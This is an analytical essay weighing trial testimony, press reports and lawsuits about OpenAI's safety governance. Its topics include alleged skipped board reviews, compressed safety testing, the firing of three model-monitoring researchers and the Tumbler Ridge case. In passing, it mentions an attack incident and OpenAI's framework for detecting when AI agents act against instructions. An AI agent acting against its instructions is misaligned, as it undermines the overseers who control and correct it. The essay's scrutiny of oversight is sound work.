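OpenAI's lawyers challenged Campbell's broader criticism. Under cross-examination, she agreed that building artificial general intelligence probably required a lot of money, and said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Neither concession contradicts what she said about India. If she is right, the board's right to decide gave it little control, because Microsoft already had the model and could deploy it without asking.

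The second dispute was over what Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Peters, 2026; Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

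Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati's answer supports the claim about a false statement, but it doesn't establish that anyone released a model without review. Molo also put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, who said that a board couldn't accept such conduct. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume that the facts were true, so his opinion isn't evidence that they were.

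Murati's testimony is particularly relevant to merged roles because she had managed the engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. One executive below Altman therefore already oversaw all four. By her account, the suggestion to skip the review came from above her. A separate head of safety who reported to Altman could have received the same suggestion from him. A rule that the board must see any exemption in writing, signed by the lawyer who granted it, would have been more useful than a different reporting structure.

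Two former directors described a similar problem at board level. Tasha McCauley testified that the board hadn't trusted the information it was getting, and that Altman hadn't told it about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about that launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and McCauley agree on this point. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will tell an independent board less than it needs. McCauley concluded that governments should regulate AI more strongly, because it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive.

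The court didn't settle any of this. Early in the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She later accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. That ruling for OpenAI doesn't mean the court preferred Altman's account of the safety board to Murati's.

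### Jan Leike and the compute he didn't get

When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His more specific complaint was that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. People often quote the "shiny products" line, however, as a warning against letting product teams run safety.

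Superalignment was a distinct team with two senior leaders and a publicly promised budget. If Leike was right, that wasn't enough, because other people controlled the computing power. OpenAI responded to the departures by shutting the team down and, in its words, "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". That might have brought the researchers closer to the computing power, but it also removed the one team that could complain that it hadn't received its share.

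A sceptic could say that Leike's criticism helped his next employer, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but this is harder to say about some of the other critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left a month earlier because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees submitted a brief in Musk's case. Markov, one of the twelve, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. People who risk or give up money to criticise a company are probably sincere, though they can still be mistaken.

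Published criticism can also look more plentiful than it is. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described a long compilation by two watchdog groups that included Leike's remark. OpenAI didn't respond to her request for comment. She noted that much of the material had already appeared elsewhere. Counting Leike's post, the articles that quoted it and the compilation as separate pieces of evidence would count one person several times.

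### Months of testing, then days

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the work. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, and one of them said they discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

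Both sides could be right. A company that automates a list of known tests can do in a day what used to take weeks. The trouble is with dangers that aren't on the list, which somebody has to find by trying things out. Suppose, as a rough model, that a group of testers has the same small chance of finding such a danger every day and takes 60 days on average. The chance of finding it within $t$ days is then

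$$1 - e^{-t/60},$$

which is 95% for six months and 11% for one week. With ten times as many testers, all working independently, a week would give them a 69% chance. OpenAI could therefore make up for some of the lost time by adding people, but automating the known tests wouldn't help with this part of the work.

The two newspapers relied mainly on anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it had become careless. But the reports describe the same pressure to test quickly, for different models nearly a year apart. OpenAI had a separate Preparedness team in both periods. The pressure therefore predates the July 2026 merger, and a separate reporting line doesn't make an evaluator better at finding an unlisted danger in a week.

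### Three dismissals and a letter

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. All three had worked on monitoring its models, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. They published a letter to the company's leadership on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

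Each of the three says that OpenAI gave a different reason:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, without details and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied it.
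- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT team to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive immediately.

Korbak says OpenAI fired him because of his warnings about the monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI denies this and says it fired the three researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Its reply also mentioned "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but gave no details, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

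Companies often have good reasons to keep a dismissal private. But because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details, outsiders can't check its claim, and the researchers can only infer its managers' motives. Both explanations could also be true. An employee may break a rule that managers usually overlook, and they may enforce it because he has become a nuisance. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would have to compare how OpenAI treated other people who had shared similar information without raising concerns.

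In an open letter, safety researchers fired by OpenAI said that nothing like the Hugging Face investigation had happened before and that the company was writing its internal policies as it went along. Korbak thought he was following the company's norms. Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

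If that is accurate, informal approval didn't protect them. A company where people take on urgent work without waiting for a formal assignment can respond quickly to a crisis, but its employees may have no proof that their work was approved when someone senior later decides they went too far. Safety staff are especially exposed to this risk because their work sometimes requires them to tell outsiders things that embarrass their employer.

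The researchers' three main recommendations were that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let safety staff talk openly with experts elsewhere. OpenAI agreed with the first two in its reply, and in November it signed agreements with four outside organisations. The fear expressed in the letter, that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end such work, therefore did not come true. OpenAI has followed the third recommendation less fully, since it limits which employees may talk to Apollo Research, one of the four organisations.

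In the letter, the three former employees also warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not the best judges of this, because they had just left, were angry and were presumably still in touch with their friends. They also claimed that nearly 400 employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If so, many people at OpenAI were willing to sign their names to an unwelcome opinion that summer. An anonymous survey could show whether they still are.

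### What plaintiffs allege

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack makes the most direct claim about OpenAI's culture. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the suit in November 2026 and called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His office also said OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

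No court has tested these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for recognising when agents act against instructions.

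"Culture" is also hard to prove from one incident. The staff who let an evaluation continue on 27 June may have cared more about speed than safety, or they may have been careful people who didn't know what another team had seen in May. Their messages from that day would help show which. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. If the case goes far enough, it could produce much better evidence than the original accusation.

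Another group of lawsuits is about a decision OpenAI made after release. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company deactivated the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty more complaints, which other people who had been at the school filed on 2 September.

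The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations to be a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators. The most important part of this claim is that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and Altman approved it. The complaint that Bond quotes makes that part "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs think it is true but don't know it first-hand.

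Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. Kwon also denied that political or public-relations considerations had played any part.

Kwon's denial is specific, and OpenAI would look very bad if documents contradicted it. But the statement Bond quotes doesn't cover whether the investigators recommended calling the police, or who made the final decision if they did. Altman has apologised for the company's failure to alert the police. If the plaintiffs are right, separating safety staff from the people who build models isn't always enough, because communications staff can also have reasons to prefer silence. If Kwon is right, the investigators answered to neither product nor communications, but that independence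 didn't prevent a decision the company later regretted.

### How much weight to give each account

Sworn testimony deserves the most weight when it describes specific events, especially if the witness saw them herself and admits something that doesn't help her side. Campbell's description of the Indian release is more convincing because she also conceded that the model wasn't very dangerous, and the concession is more convincing alongside the description. Kolter knew first-hand how many formal requests there were, and his count of two could be checked against internal records. Murati took part in the events, but her testimony about Altman's honesty was partly her judgment of him.

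The academic interviews come next, mainly as evidence of recurring patterns. The researchers asked many people similar questions, and the interviewees weren't trying to win a case. But readers can't check what a particular interviewee said about a particular product.

The public accounts of staff such as Leike and Korbak come next, along with newspaper reports that rely on several anonymous sources. Leike put his name and reputation behind his claims, and the Financial Times could compare what eight people told it, but nobody cross-examined any of these sources.

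Unproven allegations in lawsuits and companies' denials of them rank lowest as evidence, because lawyers and spokespeople choose the version that helps their side. An allegation or denial is more useful when it includes a claim that somebody could check, such as whom the investigators report to.

The people missing from these interviews, testimony and court filings are mostly those who stayed at their companies. Satisfied safety staff have little reason to call a reporter or file a lawsuit. Suppose OpenAI has 200 safety staff, of whom 140 think working inside research helps and 60 think it does harm. If ten of the critics and only two of the others speak publicly, five out of every six people outsiders hear from will be critics, even though 70% of the staff think the arrangement helps.

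The bias could also run the other way, because staff who own many shares, or who saw what happened to Korbak, may keep their doubts to themselves. Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 to do safety research and was its chief futurist when he testified, held millions of dollars' worth of its shares, according to Lopatto and Field. Much of the testimony they reported was about Musk and the company's early years, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

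Mark Chen has argued for the merged arrangement, but he also announced it himself. The engineer who praised the Codex team's speed didn't describe how anyone evaluated the model. A better witness would be an evaluator who has worked both in a separate department and inside a research team, and who prefers the research team. She could say whether she heard about new features earlier there, and whether her colleagues ever talked her out of a finding that later turned out to be right.
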